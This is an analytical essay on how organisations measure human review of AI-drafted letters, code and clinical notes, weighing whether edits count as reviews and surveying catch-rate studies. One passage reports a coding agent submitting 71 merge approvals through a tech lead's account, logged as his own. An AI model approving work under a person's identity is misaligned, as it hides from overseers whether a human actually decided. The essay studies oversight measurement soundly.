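One objection is that separate records take more work. An office that sends 200 letters a month, each with five recorded acts, would need to make 1,000 entries a month. Xexéo himself warns that asking authors for more decisions can lead to fatigue, inconsistency and false precision.

Software can do much of this recording. *Who Asked for This?* (2026) describes a writing system that stores each request to an AI with its purpose, the passage it concerns, and the text before and after. For code, tools that use Cursor's Agent Trace format could supply some of the same information. People would mainly have to record what they decided and what they read. *AI to Learn 2.0* (2026) suggests keeping a minimum record instead of archiving everything. The record covers the AI tools and their purpose, the data they could access, what the responsible person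 accepted, changed or rejected, and the checks done before release.

An office could also keep full records for a random sample, as Chan and colleagues propose for their oversight metric. If it sampled 100 letters out of several thousand and found that a colleague had read 60 of them, the true share would probably be within about 10 percentage points of 60%. That is accurate enough to detect a large fall in checking, but not a small one.

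Dependence on self-reports is a harder problem. Software can record that the colleague had version 3 open for four minutes, but not that she read it. She may have checked every date before approving it, or approved it quickly so she could go home. People's memories of who contributed what are also unreliable, so filling in the record at the end of the month would make the problem worse.

A defender of the view can reply that a simple "reviewed" box has the same weakness and is harder to challenge. With a fuller record, someone can see that an approval came before the final version existed, or that a colleague approved a 40-page report a minute after opening it. Marking each entry as logged by software or declared by a person would let a statistician report the two separately. Such a record would expose some false claims of review, but not those of a colleague who leaves the report open for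 an hour while doing something else.

Finally, an organisation that wants to publish one number still needs a rule. Suppose an office has full records for 100 letters that an AI drafted:

| What counts as a reviewed letter | Letters | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| A person read or edited it at some point after the first draft | 90 | 90% |
| A person read or edited it after the AI's last change | 60 | 60% |
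| Someone who had not requested, written or edited it read the version that went out | 25 | 25% |

All three rows come from the same records, which don't determine which row should be the headline. A manager who has seen all three results has an obvious reason to prefer 90%. Supporters of separate records can reasonably answer that the office could choose its rule before collecting the data, or publish all three rows. If it also releases the underlying records without the tenants' details, outsiders can apply their own rule. But if it publishes only the 90%, the records don't help its readers.

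## Whether a person's edit counts as a review

An organisation with full records still has to decide which recorded acts count as reviews. A colleague's reading of the final version of a letter clearly counts. But often the only person who looked at an AI's draft is the person who requested it, who changed a few words and sent it. Her edit is good evidence that she read at least part of the draft, but it also makes her one of its authors, and people don't usually count an author's rereading as a review.

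### One hundred changes

Suppose a software team merges 100 changes in a month, all of equal length and importance. In the table, "a second person" means an independent reviewer.

| How the team made the change | Changes | A second person reviewed |
|---|---|---|
| AI draft, unedited | 30 | 12 |
| AI draft, lightly edited by the requester | 25 | 10 |
| AI draft, heavily edited by the requester | 15 | 9 |
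| Human draft, under half of it revised by an AI | 10 | 6 |
| Human only | 20 | 16 |
| Total | 100 | 53 |

The requester changed more than half of the text in the heavily edited drafts, so a 50% threshold reclassifies them as human work. Under that rule, the lightly edited drafts still count as AI work, and the human drafts that an AI partly revised still count as human work.

Review coverage then depends on what the team counts as AI work and on whether it counts the requester's edits as reviews:

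| What counts as AI work | AI changes | A second person reviewed | A second person reviewed or the requester edited |
|---|---|---|---|
| The AI wrote the first draft | 70 | 31 (44%) | 52 (74%) |
| 50% threshold | 55 | 22 (40%) | 37 (67%) |
| Any part came from an AI | 80 | 37 (46%) | 58 (73%) |

The authorship rule changes independent coverage by only 6 percentage points, from 40% to 46%. Counting edits as reviews adds 26 to 30 points under every rule. In the first row, the increase comes from the 21 drafts (30% of the 70) that the requester edited and no colleague reviewed. The authorship rule could matter more in a real team. For instance, if colleagues had skipped all 15 heavily edited drafts, independent coverage would be 31% under the first-draft rule but still 40% under the 50% threshold.

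In the last row, writing one of the ten human drafts does not count as reviewing it, because the person wrote before the AI made its changes. A team that counted any human involvement as a review would report 62 out of 80, or 78%, including four changes where possibly nobody had seen the AI's wording.

### Counting one act twice

The manager of this team could also report 95%. The 50% threshold removes the 15 heavily edited drafts from the AI total, leaving 55. If the manager still counts those edits as reviews of AI work, the numerator is 52 (the 12 unedited drafts that colleagues reviewed plus all 40 edited ones). Coverage is then 52/55, or 95%, but the manager has counted each of the 15 rewrites both as human work and as reviewed AI work.

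A reader may not suspect a mistake, because 95% looks plausible. If the requesters had rewritten two more of the drafts that nobody had reviewed, the figure would have been 54/53, or 102%, and the mistake would have been more obvious.

A team can also count one draft twice by adding edits and reviews together. For 70 AI drafts, requesters made 40 edits and colleagues did 31 reviews, which gives 71 events, or 101% of the drafts. The 19 drafts with both an edit and a review were counted twice. This mistake is easy to make with software logs because they list edits and approvals as separate entries.

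Two checks catch these errors. Every item in the numerator must also be in the denominator, and each item can appear only once, however many people worked on it. The first check removes the 15 rewrites from the 52 and gives 37/55, or 67%. The second removes the 19 duplicates from the 71 and gives 52/70, or 74%. Both calculations are arithmetically sound but still treat editing as reviewing.

Rewritten drafts that leave the AI total move to the human total. Under the 50% threshold, the team has 45 human changes, of which a second person reviewed 31 (69%). If the team publishes that figure next to the one for AI work, it can't hide unreviewed changes by reclassifying them. It could also publish independent coverage for everything it merged, which is 53% under any authorship rule. That figure wouldn't measure how well the team checks AI work in particular, but relabelling drafts couldn't raise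 it.

### The case for counting edits

Someone who corrects a date in a letter has at least looked at the date. An approval can be weaker evidence of review, because a colleague can approve a letter without opening it. It would be odd to count that approval as a review but not an hour of rewriting.

The requester may also know things that a colleague doesn't. The housing officer remembers which repair date she agreed with the plumber. A colleague who sees only the letter has no reason to question a wrong but plausible date.

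Reviewers seem to value the requester's check. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* surveyed 239 practitioners from 31 countries about AI-written pull requests. Respondents were more willing to spend time on one if somebody had tested it beyond the automatic checks, could explain why the project needed it, and would maintain it after it was merged. If the person submitting the code hasn't done this work, the reviewer has to, and the paper calls the extra work "reviewability debt". It also cites a count of AI policies in 118 of the 1,000 most popular GitHub projects, 74% of which required human involvement. But the respondents were describing what they wanted before they reviewed the code, and weren't offering to skip their own review if the requester had already checked it.

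Some teams have no second person to review the work. A programmer who works alone and corrects an agent's code line by line has an independent coverage of 0%, the same as one who merges whatever the agent produces. Most people would trust the first programmer's code more, but a statistic limited to independent reviews can't show the difference.

### The case against

Teams that review code don't usually exempt a change because its author read it while writing it, so rewriting 60% of a change shouldn't count as reviewing it either. In the example, colleagues reviewed 80% of the human-only changes and 60% of the heavily edited AI drafts. Counting edits as reviews would raise the figure for the AI drafts to 100%, making the mixed work look better checked than the human work, although people typed most of both.

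A requester who edits an AI's draft is a second reader of the AI's part, whereas nobody else has seen the code a programmer writes alone. Her reading therefore deserves some credit, but it doesn't give a second check on the sentences she added or catch mistakes in what she asked for. Suppose the housing officer misremembers the rent rules and asks for code that charges a fee after three days instead of five. The AI does as she asked, and she tidies the code and approves it because it matches her request. A colleague who compared it with the tenancy agreement would find the error.

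In *Who Approved This?*, Manji (2026) surveyed two engineers at a London startup, who made a similar point. Both reported that review had mattered when it tested a change against something outside the diff (the list of lines the change adds and removes). Two colleagues at one company are thin evidence, but the point is plausible because someone polishing a draft mostly looks at the draft.

An edit also shows only that the person worked on the part she edited. With search-and-replace, a requester can rename a variable in half the lines of the late-fee function and never read the line that decides who pays. (The next section covers experiments on how many errors people miss when they edit AI drafts.)

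A statistic that treats edits as reviews also misses more reviews as AI improves. If a requester reads an accurate draft closely and finds nothing to correct, she makes no edit, so the statistic doesn't count her review, though it would have if she had added a comma. If next year's AI makes half as many mistakes, requesters may edit far fewer drafts. Coverage would then fall even if they read as much as before.

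The arguments against seem stronger to the extent that the statistic is meant to show independent checking, which is how readers are likely to understand the word "reviewed". But they don't justify throwing the edits away. The team could divide its 70 AI drafts like this:

| Strongest recorded check | Drafts | Share |
|---|---|---|
| A second person reviewed the draft | 31 | 44% |
| The requester edited it, and no one else reviewed it | 21 | 30% |
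| Neither | 18 | 26% |

Each draft appears once, so the shares add up to 100%. A reader who counts edits as reviews can add the first two rows and get 74%, and one who doesn't can use the first row alone, which is 44%. The last row shouldn't be called "unread", because some requesters may have read their drafts without changing them. If they declared this at the time, the team could move those drafts to the second row and rename that row "self-review".

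### Rules that require a second person

GitHub's rule for Copilot doesn't count the requester's approval toward the approvals a project requires. An earlier version of GitHub's instructions mentions that she can change the code on Copilot's branch herself. Neither version makes an exception for a requester who has edited the code, so her approval doesn't count whether she changed one character or most of the lines.

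Microsoft's *Assigning, tracking, and troubleshooting Copilot coding agent tasks* explains that the rule is meant to ensure "an independent review before merge". According to this page, the requester "cannot approve" the pull request at all, while according to GitHub she can, but her approval doesn't count. If the 70 AI drafts in the example had all been Copilot pull requests in a project with this rule, the team couldn't have merged the 39 that no second person reviewed.

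The rule requires a second account to approve the change, but that account no longer has to belong to a person. By default, Copilot's reviews are comments that don't count toward the required approvals. In September 2026, GitHub announced an option, still in public preview, that lets administrators make Copilot's approvals count across an organisation or in a single project. A company with several organisations on GitHub can leave the option off for all of them or let each one decide. In a single project, administrators can also limit which files Copilot can approve, so a team might let it approve changes to the user manual but not to the payment system. If someone adds commits after Copilot approves, the approval lapses.

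Suppose a programmer has an agent write some code, reads every line, and opens the pull request from her own account. If the project requires one approval from somebody else, her reading doesn't count. With the option enabled, Copilot's approval would count, so the project could merge the code without a second person looking at it. It's less clear whether Copilot's approval counts when Copilot also wrote the code. According to Microsoft's page, Copilot's pull requests need human approval, but GitHub's announcement doesn't mention an exception for them.

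Even an approval from a person's account may not come from that person. *Who Approved This?* describes a startup that builds software for analysing loans, where Manji is the technical lead. From 3 October 2026, all 263 changes merged into the startup's main codebase, excluding those by bots, had an approval from an account other than the author's. But for 71 of them (27%), the only such approval was one that a coding agent had submitted through Manji's account. GitHub recorded these as ordinary approvals by Manji.

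Manji sometimes decided and had the agent pass the decision on, and sometimes let the agent decide, but kept no record of which was which. Coverage was therefore 100% if every approval from a person's account counts, and 73% if these 71 approvals are excluded. The share that people actually approved is probably in between, provided the engineers decided the other approvals themselves. One of the engineers also relied on review agents, but checked their findings before deciding.

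The startup was preparing for a SOC 2 audit, which examines how a business controls its systems, including changes to its software. Auditors who look for "separation of duties" want to see that whoever made a change didn't also approve it. The SOC 2 criterion for software changes requires an organisation to authorise, test and approve them in a controlled way, but it doesn't require two people to be involved. The startup chose to use approvals from a second account as its evidence, then found that they didn't show whether a person had made the decision. Manji recommends keeping separate records of who made the decision and which account was used.

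### When the reviewer becomes an editor

So far the editor has been the requester. A colleague who starts out as a reviewer can also end up editing. Researchers inspected 364 merged pull requests by AI agents for *Why Are Agentic Pull Requests Merged or Rejected?* (2026) and looked for signs that people had shaped the result:

| What the record showed | Pull requests | Share |
|---|---|---|
| The reviewer added commits | 28 | 7.7% |
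| A feedback loop | 28 | 7.7% |
| Neither | 288 | 79.1% |
| Unclear | 20 | 5.5% |

Some of the 288 may have been reviewed, since a reviewer who reads the code and approves it straight away leaves no sign of a feedback loop. The results also differ greatly by tool. All but two of the 56 pull requests in the first two rows came from Copilot or Devin, another coding agent, and only one of the 167 by OpenAI's Codex was in those rows. Some users of the other tools may have corrected the code before opening the pull request, which this kind of study can't detect.

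The definition of independent review used here excludes anyone who edited the work, which is a problem for the 28 pull requests in the first row. Suppose a colleague reads 500 lines, corrects a spelling mistake in a comment and approves the rest. Her review would not count as independent because of that correction. It would make more sense to count her as an independent reviewer of the version she read and treat her commit as new work. The team might decide that a spelling correction needs no further review, but if she rewrote the fee calculation, another person should check that part.

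An edit can invalidate an earlier review. Manji's team had set GitHub to dismiss an approval whenever someone added new commits. In the 100-change example, 19 AI drafts had both an edit by the requester and a review by a colleague. If the requester edited 5 of those after the review, the colleague never saw the final versions. Independent coverage by first draft would then fall from 31/70 to 26/70, or 37%, while a team that counted edits as reviews would still report 74%.

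Reviewers can also shape code without editing it. Duma and colleagues compared pull requests by agents and by people in the same projects. Their counts of reviewers imply that at least one person reviewed 30% of the agents' pull requests and 31% of the people's. But many of the comments on the agents' pull requests were commands to an AI agent, as described earlier.

A reviewer can ask for changes without becoming an author. A comment such as "This fails when the list is empty" points out a fault and leaves the programmer to find a solution. "Rewrite this with a queue and add a second table" is closer to a request for new work, and a reviewer who gives an agent that instruction is partly responsible for the design, so she is no longer a fully independent judge of it. Sorting thousands of comments by this distinction would be hard, and the fixed word patterns that Duma and colleagues used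 could not do it. A simpler safeguard is to count a review only if somebody other than the requester looked at the code after the agent's last change.

### Review rates in open-source AI projects

The largest set of review rates here comes from the study Bodkin and colleagues did to support their proposal for comprehension audits. They collected pull requests from 2,135 GitHub projects belonging to 224 organisations. Of these organisations, 179 are AI developers, and the study covers all of their public projects. The other 45 are larger organisations such as Google and Microsoft, and the study covers only their AI projects. The researchers compared the first quarter of 2024, before coding agents were in wide use, with the three quarters from October 2025 to June 2026. Each quarter had between about 54,000 and 162,000 merged pull requests.

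A merged pull request counted as human-reviewed if at least one human account other than the author's had reviewed it within eight weeks of its creation. The researchers left out accounts that GitHub labels as bots and those with name endings such as "-bot" or "-agent". Pull requests that the author merged without any review stayed in the denominator.

They divided the pull requests into three groups. The first came from what they call fleet operators, 42 accounts that each merged at least 300 pull requests in a single quarter. The rest they split by whether they had found traces of AI use, such as a line in a commit naming Claude. These are the figures for June 2026:

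| Group | Merged pull requests | Human-reviewed | Same, weighted by contributors | Human comments per 1,000 lines |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI use detected | 33,535 | 78.8% | 78.2% | 1.82 |
| AI use detected | 9,697 | 71.2% | 78.1% | 1.44 |
| Fleet accounts | 7,781 | 19.8% | 43.9% | 0.80 |

The first percentage pools all pull requests, so the projects that merge the most have the most influence. By that measure, people reviewed AI-assisted work less often than other work in every month of the later period, with a median gap of 8.1 points. The gap disappears in the second percentage, which averages over projects and gives more weight to those with more contributors. This suggests that some busy projects with a lot of AI-assisted work have low review rates, not that reviewers in general neglect such work.

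Fleet accounts had a review rate of about 50% in early 2024 and 20% in June 2026. Bodkin and colleagues define these accounts by volume alone and didn't examine what their pull requests contained, so these figures can't be taken as the review rate for fully automated work. Fleet accounts' share of the merged pull requests in the three groups rose from 4.7% to 15.2% between the first quarter of 2024 and the second quarter of 2026. Across the three groups, coverage fell from about 76% in early 2024 to about 68% in June 2026, even though it rose slightly for work without detected AI use. An organisation could see the same pattern if a few people started running many agents while everyone else worked as before.

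Agarwal and colleagues found a trend in the opposite direction. In their sample of public projects, the share of merged agent pull requests with no human review fell from over 50% in mid-2025 to about 14% by early 2026, which matches their rate for human work. (The 30.5% for human work given earlier is an average over projects.) But they count the requester's own comments as human review, so part of the drop could come from requesters commenting on code they had asked for.

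The comment rates in the last column seem to show a steep decline in attention. In early 2024, pull requests without AI use received 3.96 comments per 1,000 lines. By June 2026, the rate had fallen to 46% of that for pull requests without detected AI use and 36% for those with it. Bodkin and colleagues counted only comments on particular lines in pull requests that a person had reviewed, up to 20 per reviewer per pull request.

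Much of that decline is due to longer pull requests. The totals in the paper's appendix allow a rough calculation for those that people reviewed:

| | Average lines | Comments per 1,000 lines | Comments per pull request |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI use, early 2024 | 366 | 3.96 | 1.45 |
| No AI use detected, June 2026 | 603 | 1.82 | 1.10 |
| AI use detected, June 2026 | 772 | 1.44 | 1.11 |

For work without detected AI use, comments per pull request fell by about a quarter rather than half, and AI-assisted pull requests received as many comments as the others. Reviewers may be leaving roughly the same number of comments on each pull request, regardless of its length. That is still a concern because a longer change has more places for a mistake, but it's different from reviewers losing interest in AI-written code. The number of comments is also a rough measure of reading, since a reviewer who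 studies 600 lines and finds no fault leaves no comment, while one who tells an agent to rename a variable adds one.

### Whether a requester is "other than the author"

The study's definition of a review may count self-reviews when an agent opens the pull request. To detect AI work, Bodkin and colleagues used a list of authors that includes accounts such as Copilot's and Devin's. If a programmer asks Copilot for a change, Copilot's account is the author. The programmer has a human account that isn't the author's, so her approval appears to meet the definition if it is read literally, even though GitHub ignores that approval. The appendix excludes self-reviews but has no rule for identifying who asked an agent for a change.

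It's unclear whether this affected the published rates, because the paper doesn't state whether they include pull requests that bots opened. The totals suggest that they mostly don't. In the second quarter of 2026, the projects merged 161,565 pull requests, but the three groups add up to 145,044, about 10% fewer. About 10% of all pull requests submitted that quarter came from accounts that the study doesn't class as human. The match may be a coincidence, but leaving out the bots' pull requests would explain it.

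If so, the comparison would leave out the pull requests that agents opened under their own names, which are the clearest cases of AI work. It would cover only AI-assisted work that people submitted from their own accounts. The requester is usually the recorded author of that work, so the study correctly ignores her approval, and the requester problem has little effect on the rates. The study would still count an approval that an agent had submitted through a colleague's account, as happened at Manji's company.

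Later studies could include the agents' own pull requests and account for who requested them. GitHub has to identify the person who asked Copilot for a pull request in order to discount their approval, and Microsoft's guide shows a project timeline where Copilot starts work on behalf of a named user. If researchers can collect those names, they could publish the review rate with and without the requesters' approvals.

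## What people catch when they edit AI drafts

Whether an edit deserves to count as a review depends partly on how often people who edit an AI draft find the errors in it. The figure that would answer this is a catch rate:

Catch rate = errors the editor corrected ÷ errors in the draft

An office's logs normally contain neither number. They show how much of the text changed, which is a misleading measure of checking. The housing officer might soften the last line of a letter without looking at the repair date, or she might read every line, find nothing wrong and change nothing.

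To measure a catch rate, researchers need to know which errors the draft contained. The surest way is to choose them in advance.

### Doctors and four faulty replies

In a simulation published in *npj Digital Medicine*, Biro and colleagues (2025) gave 20 primary care doctors 18 patient messages each, with AI-drafted replies that they could edit before "sending". The figures here come from two summaries, Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages* and PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*. The doctors came from 13 clinical sites in the Baltimore-Washington area. Four of the drafts contained serious errors. One had a typo in the name of a medicine, one gave outdated advice on COVID-19 vaccination, one overlooked urgent signs of a blood clot, and one mistook a child's diabetic ketoacidosis, a life-threatening complication of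 diabetes, for a stomach bug.

On average the doctors missed about two-thirds of the faulty drafts. At least 13 of the 20 missed each one, and only one doctor corrected all four. Depending on the draft, between 35% and 45% of the doctors sent it without any edit. These percentages are enough to estimate what happened to a typical faulty draft:

| What the doctor did with a faulty draft | Doctors out of 20 |
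|---|---|
| Sent it unedited | 7 to 9 |
| Edited it but left the error in | About 4 to 6 |
| Corrected the error | About 7 |

11 to 13 doctors edited the typical faulty draft, but only about 7 fixed what was wrong with it. A statistic that counted every edited draft as reviewed would report 55% to 65% coverage for these drafts, although only about a third were corrected. The summaries don't give the share of the 14 sound drafts that doctors left unedited, so they can't show how often a doctor read a good draft carefully and sent it unchanged.

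Medical Economics reports that 90% of the doctors trusted the AI's performance and 75% considered the drafts safe to use. Biro and colleagues suspect that a run of good drafts made the doctors less watchful. If they are right, doctors could miss a larger share of errors in real work, where serious errors are probably rarer than the study's 4 in 18. But doctors may also read more carefully when a real patient will act on the reply.

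Doctors at work can also ignore a draft. *Utilization of Generative AI-drafted Responses for Managing Patient-Provider Communication* (2025) used audit logs to follow 75 health professionals at a large New York health system, who used the AI's drafts only 19.4% of the time. If they mostly discarded the bad drafts, the ones they used would contain fewer errors than those in the simulation. The simulation is good evidence that qualified people can leave a dangerous mistake in a draft they edit, but its catch rate of one-third is a rough figure even for this task, because it comes from only 20 doctors and four errors.

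### How much doctors change in visit notes

Field studies have much larger samples but usually don't list the errors. Many recent ones cover AI scribes, which listen to a consultation and draft the doctor's note. *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI* (Taylor, Jost and colleagues, 2026) describes a two-month pilot in 2024 in which 31 doctors at the University of California, Davis used a scribe for 7,545 notes. The scribe's maker supplied editing data for 960 of them. Of those notes, the median had 9% of its words changed, and 14.9% had no edits.

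The doctors also rated 356 drafts for errors. They reported omissions in 18%, invented content in 11.5% and wrongly included or misattributed information in 9.3%. In 5.3% of drafts, they found an error that could cause serious harm if uncorrected. But 68% of the drafts had no reported problem. If the two samples are comparable, about 85% of notes were edited and at most 32% had a reported error, so at least 53% of all notes were edited despite having no reported error, which would make an edit weak evidence that the doctor found a mistake.

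The ear, nose and throat doctors gave full marks to all 26 drafts they rated, yet they changed a median of 34% of the words in the 21 notes with editing data. Family doctors changed 8%, even though some of their drafts scored less than half marks. All the doctors used the same scribe, but the average share of words changed ranged from 1.9% for one doctor to 69.3% for another. A hospital that used the amount of editing to measure vigilance would mostly be measuring doctors' habits and specialties.

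Doctors edit correct notes for many reasons. According to *Clinicians’ rationale for editing ambient AI–drafted clinical notes*, some rewrite drafts to fit the conventions of their specialty, or because billing staff and lawyers may examine the note later. Doctors also edit what other doctors write. In *Evaluating Hospital Course Summarization by an Electronic Health Record–Based Large Language Model*, doctors revised summaries of 100 hospital stays to meet a quality standard. They changed 31.5% of the AI's summaries on average and 44.8% of those written by other doctors.

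The AI's summaries may have been better, but people may also edit less when a text looks finished, whether or not it is right. *Accepted with Minor Revisions* (2025) had researchers edit abstracts without knowing whether a person or an AI had written them. The researchers changed about 63 fewer characters in the AI's abstracts and were more confident in their edits. If people edit less because a text looks finished, they may also miss a wrong number in a smoothly written AI draft.

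Some of the evidence on visit notes is more encouraging, because it shows clinicians changing clinical content much more often than wording or tone. Guo, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *What do clinicians edit in ambient AI-drafted clinical documentation?*, examined 200 notes edited by 73 clinicians in 33 specialties. They divided the changes into 713 passages and labelled what each one altered, allowing several labels per passage. Tests and procedures came up in 40% of passages, symptoms in 30%, medicines in 27% and diagnoses in 26%. In one example, a draft listed a prescription for an epilepsy drug as "Keppra one pump", and the clinician corrected it to 500 mg. A clinician who makes this kind of edit has clearly read the sentence and thought about it.

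Some edits also depend on knowledge that a second reader wouldn't have. *Actionable Feedback* (2026) estimates that more than 45% of notes from a set of 30,000 patient encounters had at least one edit with no basis in the material the AI had worked from. The clinician presumably knew something the AI hadn't been given, so a colleague comparing the draft with the same material couldn't have made the edit.

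None of these studies counted the errors left in the signed notes. Taylor and colleagues asked doctors to report errors in drafts of their own notes, so a doctor who overlooked a mistake while editing could easily have overlooked it in the survey. An outside audit avoids this problem, but its error count depends on the standard used. Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *One note in three*, audited 565 drafts by three commercial scribes. Their search produced 13,678 candidate errors. A filter for importance reduced these to 5,898, and 618 were left after two AI models had tried to refute each one. Between 28% and 97% of the notes in their sample had a verified failure, depending on the standard. Catch rates use the error count as their denominator, so two hospitals with different standards could report very different rates for equally careful doctors.

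### Two hospital trials with opposite results

Another design replaces error counts with expert ratings of the text before and after editing. Two hospital experiments with this design led to opposite conclusions about the drafts.

In the first, Song, Park and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Model Assistant for Emergency Department Discharge Documentation*, had six emergency doctors in Seoul write discharge notes for 50 cases. After a break of an hour, the doctors got the same cases again with an AI draft to edit. Three other doctors scored all the notes from 1 to 5 without knowing how each had been produced:

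| | Doctor alone | AI draft, unedited | AI draft after editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.03 | 4.34 | 4.23 |
| Correctness | 4.20 | 4.45 | 4.38 |
| Conciseness | 4.11 | 3.98 | 4.23 |
| Clinical usefulness | 3.85 | 4.16 | 4.17 |

Editing made the notes shorter and slightly less complete and correct. The drop in correctness means little, because it was 0.07 points on a five-point scale, the raters agreed poorly on that measure, and the difference was no longer significant when Song and colleagues used only each rater's first look at a case. Still, there is no sign that editing made the notes more accurate overall.

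Five of the six doctors deleted a passage in one draft that described a splint and a dressing nobody had applied. The least experienced doctor left it in. Six drafts had omissions, but the researchers didn't report whether the doctors filled them in. They compared the omissions with the doctors' handwritten notes and found that 21 of those 36 notes left out the same item.

In *Evaluating an LLM-assisted workflow for clinical documentation*, Takayama, Sado and colleagues (2026) randomised 21 eye doctors in Kyoto to edit AI drafts or write from scratch, and 17 completed the work. Each produced a discharge summary and a referral letter for six simulated patients. The edited drafts were better in most respects than the documents written from scratch, and the unedited drafts had the lowest quality of the three.

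The drafts probably explain much of the disagreement. The Seoul team had trained its AI on the hospital's own discharge notes, and the AI wrote better notes than the doctors did. The Kyoto team used a small general-purpose model to fill in templates, which gave the doctors more to repair. The Kyoto doctors also spent far longer on repairs. The median edited note in Seoul took 32 seconds, while the statistical model in the Kyoto study implies more than six minutes for an edited summary. Document length explains some of that difference.

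This means the value of editing in an organisation can change even if the editors don't. A team may greatly improve weak drafts this year, then do little more than shorten the drafts of a better AI next year. Both trials used prepared cases, and the Seoul doctors had written up the same patients an hour before, an advantage few doctors have at work.

### Translators who correct machine output

Translators have edited machine drafts for longer than most professions, and translation researchers count the errors that remain. Minder, Mestivier and Kübler (2026), in *Machine Translation and Post-Editing*, had two groups correct French machine translations of English abstracts about language technology. One group was 16 language technology researchers, who were encouraged to work on abstracts of their own papers. The other was four translators, linguists or translation students. The study then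 marked every error, before and after editing, in 24 translations that both groups had worked on.

| | Researchers in the field | Translators and linguists |
|---|---|---|
| Errors in the machine translation | 353 | 358 |
| Corrected | 255 (72%) | 194 (54%) |
| Changed but still wrong | 30 (8%) | 33 (9%) |
| Left alone | 68 (19%) | 131 (37%) |
| New errors added by the editor | 33 | 26 |
| Errors in the final text | 131 | 190 |

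The researchers edited more than the translators and left fewer errors. Their average edit rates ranged from 14% to 24% across the study's three translation programs, compared with 7% to 11% for the translators. This is the best evidence here that more editing goes with better checking.

It also shows that editing can introduce errors, so edits can need review too. About a third of the researchers' changes were to text that was already correct, and a quarter of those changes made it wrong. When the translators changed correct text, they made it wrong about a third of the time.

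The link between editing and quality reverses when we compare drafts instead of people. The translators made the most changes to the output of eTranslation, the weakest of the three programs, and their finished versions were also among the poorest. So a high edit rate can mean a careful editor or a bad draft, and edit distance alone doesn't distinguish them. Editing speed may not help either. *QE4PE* (2025), a study of professional translators who edited machine output, found no clear relation between how fast they edited and how much they improved the quality.

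Four people are too few to represent translators in general, and all the worst errors in the final texts came from one version by one of them. The researchers also knew what their own abstracts were supposed to mean. Minder and colleagues didn't pass the edited versions to a second reviser, so their figures can't show how many of the remaining 131 or 190 errors an independent check would have found. An experiment with that check would cost little by the standards of this field and would provide direct evidence on whether a requester's edit can replace a colleague's review.

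### Programmers who keep or delete

Programmers seem to repair less. *How Do Developers Edit AI-Generated Code* (2026) analysed 53,600 edits to AI-suggested code. Developers mostly either kept a suggestion nearly unchanged or removed it completely. Of the edit snapshots, 56% changed what the code did, such as by adding a method or altering the logic, and 14% improved its quality, such as by fixing syntax errors or adding comments.

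This makes edits a poor guide to whether programmers checked the code that matters for oversight. A programmer who deletes a suggestion has judged it, but the deletion leaves nothing to review. Most surviving suggestions have few edits, and you can't tell from a log whether the programmer studied them or accepted them without checking. An edit that changes what the code does may also be a new idea rather than a correction. The study has no count of remaining bugs, so it gives no catch rate.

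Later repairs are indirect evidence of what people missed. *Empirical Study on the Characteristics and Evolution of AI-usage in GitHub Repositories* (2026) looked at the first change developers made to AI-assisted code after it entered a project. Of the commit messages, 1,304 were about bug fixes and other corrections, 810 about configuration and 709 about documentation. Some errors clearly got through, but these counts don't measure how many errors developers had caught earlier, and human code needs fixing too.

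*To What Extent Does Agent-generated Code Require Maintenance?* (2026) made that comparison and found that files written by agents needed less maintenance than files written by people, with less frequent and smaller changes. Fixes made up 11.7% of the commits to the agents' files and a larger share of the commits to human ones. This may mean that the agents' code was sound, or that people checked it well before merging. It could also mean that agents get easier tasks, or that some of these files aren't used enough for anyone to find their bugs. Neither study can connect a later bug to an earlier edit, which is necessary for calculating a catch rate.

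### Why the rates differ

*LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) collects several human catch rates from other medical studies. Two of them are in the table, next to the ones above:

| Task | Share of errors caught |
|---|---|
| Doctors editing AI replies to patients | About 33% |
| Clinicians looking for omissions with the source document beside them | 50% |
| Translators and linguists correcting machine translations | 54% |
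| Radiologists looking for missing words that the rest of the text gives away | 62% on average, from 42% to 92% |
| Researchers correcting translations in their own field | 72% |

The tasks differ too much to rank the groups, but no group caught more than 72% of errors on average, even when told to look for them. The radiologists had one of the easier tasks in the table, but the weakest of the twelve missed more than half of the gaps.

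The expertise that helps people catch errors seems to be knowledge of the particular case. The doctors in Biro's study were all qualified to recognise dangerous replies, but they missed most of them. The researchers who did best at translation knew their own papers, and the doctors who spotted the imaginary splint had handled the same case an hour earlier. These results fit the earlier example of the housing officer who knows the right repair date. This is only a plausible reading, because no experiment here varied knowledge of the case while keeping the drafts the same.

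The type of error probably also affects whether people catch it, although the sources disagree about how. *For the record*, a review of voice technology in clinical documentation, warns that omissions are hard to spot because the reader has to notice something that isn't there. But Biro's doctors caught omissions about as often as factual errors, between a quarter and a third of each. That experiment had only four faulty drafts, so one unusually hard or easy error could have hidden a difference. *For the record* also reports that human review cut clinically significant errors in notes made by speech recognition from 63.6% to 7.8%. A misheard word often makes its sentence nonsensical, so readers notice it more easily than an error in fluent AI writing.

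Time pressure is the hardest of the three to assess. The doctors in Seoul finished a note in half a minute and most of them still removed the invented content, while the Kyoto doctors took minutes and improved their drafts more. But the drafts, documents and hospitals also differed. To isolate the effect of time pressure, researchers would have to give similar people the same faulty drafts with different deadlines.

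### When the AI revises a person's text

All of these people were correcting AI drafts. If the AI edits last, the writer has to notice what it changed in a text she already knows, and she may well assume the text still means the same thing.

AI revisions shift meaning. *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (2026) compared essays that people had revised after expert feedback with gpt-5-mini's revisions of the same first drafts, made with the same kind of feedback. It used embeddings, as EditLens does, to measure how far each revision had moved in meaning. The people's revisions moved a little, in various directions, while the AI's moved much further, mostly in the same direction, and ended up in a region of the embedding space where none of the human essays had been. The shifts were still large when the AI was told to make only minimal edits. *Voice Under Revision* (2026), citing work by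 Abdulhai and colleagues, describes AI revisions as drifting towards formal, impersonal language with far less use of the first person, even when the AI was asked only to correct the grammar.

Neither result shows whether writers notice. The closest evidence comes from the reverse case, in *Can You Make It Sound Like You?* (2026), where participants edited AI text to match their personal style. Their edits moved the text towards their own writing, but it remained measurably closer to the AI's. Some still felt that it captured their style. The study suggests that they may have missed some of the AI's habits, perhaps because they were looking for well-known signs such as dashes and the word "delve". It also allows that they noticed the habits and didn't care. Missing a habit of style is a much smaller failure than missing a changed fact, so this is weak evidence about whether writers notice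 changes in meaning.

Embeddings have a related limit. They are good at detecting that an essay has become more formal throughout, but they might barely change when a single digit in a dose is altered. An AI revision could therefore score as faithful despite containing a dangerous error, or score as a large shift even though the writer is happy with every sentence.

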